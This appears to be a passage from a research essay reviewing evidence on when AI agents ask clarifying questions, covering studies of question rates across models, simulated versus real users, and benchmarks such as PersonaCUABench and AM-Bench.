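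In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic prefers judgement to rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor results when a model follows them rigidly. They make an exception where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, a firm rule that an agent must ask first might make sense before it signs a loan agreement but not before it suggests a restaurant. They also acknowledge that Claude may not behave as the document describes.

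Microsoft gives designers more definite advice, which is to ask only when uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. But systems using this kind of rule asked more questions than REVOIR did, and their answers were no better.

It is hard to say whether models obey an instruction to ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) found that OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec as a whole in 72% to 89% of test prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. But the 596 prompts are short text conversations that cover 225 different points and exclude agents carrying out tasks, so the percentages are very weak evidence of how well models follow that particular instruction.

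OpenAI's models have differed widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to work out which piece a person was telling them to place. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 17% of turns with images and 24% of turns with text, while the later GPT-5.5 asked in 6% and 9%. GPT-5's questions about images were well targeted, since it asked twice as often on turns where a human partner had picked the wrong piece as on turns where the partner had picked the right one. The differences between these related models suggest that details of training affect the rate of asking more than the published rule does.

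Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that models are reluctant to ask questions because companies train them partly on people's ratings of single replies. A rater who sees only one reply is likely to find an answer more helpful than a question, because the benefit of the question comes later in the conversation. This explanation fits the newer results on reasoning effort. At the time, GPT-4 tended to answer incomplete requests directly or to hedge with a long reply covering many possibilities. The researchers also classified 600 real queries to chatbots and found that over 23% lacked something important.

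Questions should matter most before long tasks that run without supervision. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report. When a request left out a single key detail or stated it vaguely, the report often covered less of what the user needed. The agents that did best with complete requests were generally the ones whose performance fell the most when requests were very incomplete, so greater ability didn't let them guess what the user had left out.

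### Simulated users and missing costs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, who are easier to question than real people. *PersonaCUABench* cites a study that replaced the simulated customers in a well-known benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more complete in their opening requests than the people were. The simulated user in LHAW knows exactly which detail is missing and answers only questions about it, whereas real people forget, misunderstand, lose patience and change their answers.

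Researchers have checked some of these simulations. In the REVOIR experiments, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and the method still worked when the simulated user paid less attention. But small changes in a simulation can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that reviews each question before sending it. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the system raised task success by 11.7 points when the simulated user revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when the user followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which simulated user is more like a real customer.

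Experiments with people have the opposite limitation. *Is That Clear?* measured how questions affect people, but it could not test whether an assistant can tell when to ask one, because the researchers decided in advance who would get questions.

The tests also leave out a different kind of information from the kind a loan adviser lacks. They remove a year, a file name, a shoe size or a preference for oat milk, which the user knows and can state in a few words. A loan applicant may have to predict how tiring six months of overtime would be, and may get it wrong. The wording of the test requests also shows where information is missing. Pu and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes did worse when a detail was vague than when it was absent, because a phrase like "the file" led them to a confident wrong guess, while a blank could prompt them to ask. A request for help in getting a loan approved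 has neither a blank nor a vague phrase, and nothing in its wording suggests that the applicant can't spend less.

*AM-Bench* estimates that clarification would raise agents' success by about 15 points when the goal of a task is unclear, but would do little to stop them from violating constraints. The second result is discouraging for hard limits in particular, though the comparison is loose because a constraint in those tasks is a condition on the work, not on the user's life.

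*PersonaCUABench* comes closest to testing how agents handle burdens they don't know about, because its simulated users differ in income, age and time pressure. Agents completed less of the task for every simulated user than when given the original, complete requests. They completed the least for older users on low incomes, who left more unsaid than the experts did. Showing GPT-6 Astra each user's full profile did not close the gap, and it slightly reduced completion on tasks that involved finding information. But the benchmark scores completion against the same fixed task for everyone, so an agent that found a cheaper or less tiring way to serve a user short of money or time would get no credit, except perhaps in the simulated user's own rating. A proper test would require real people to follow the plans long enough to find out how burdensome they are.
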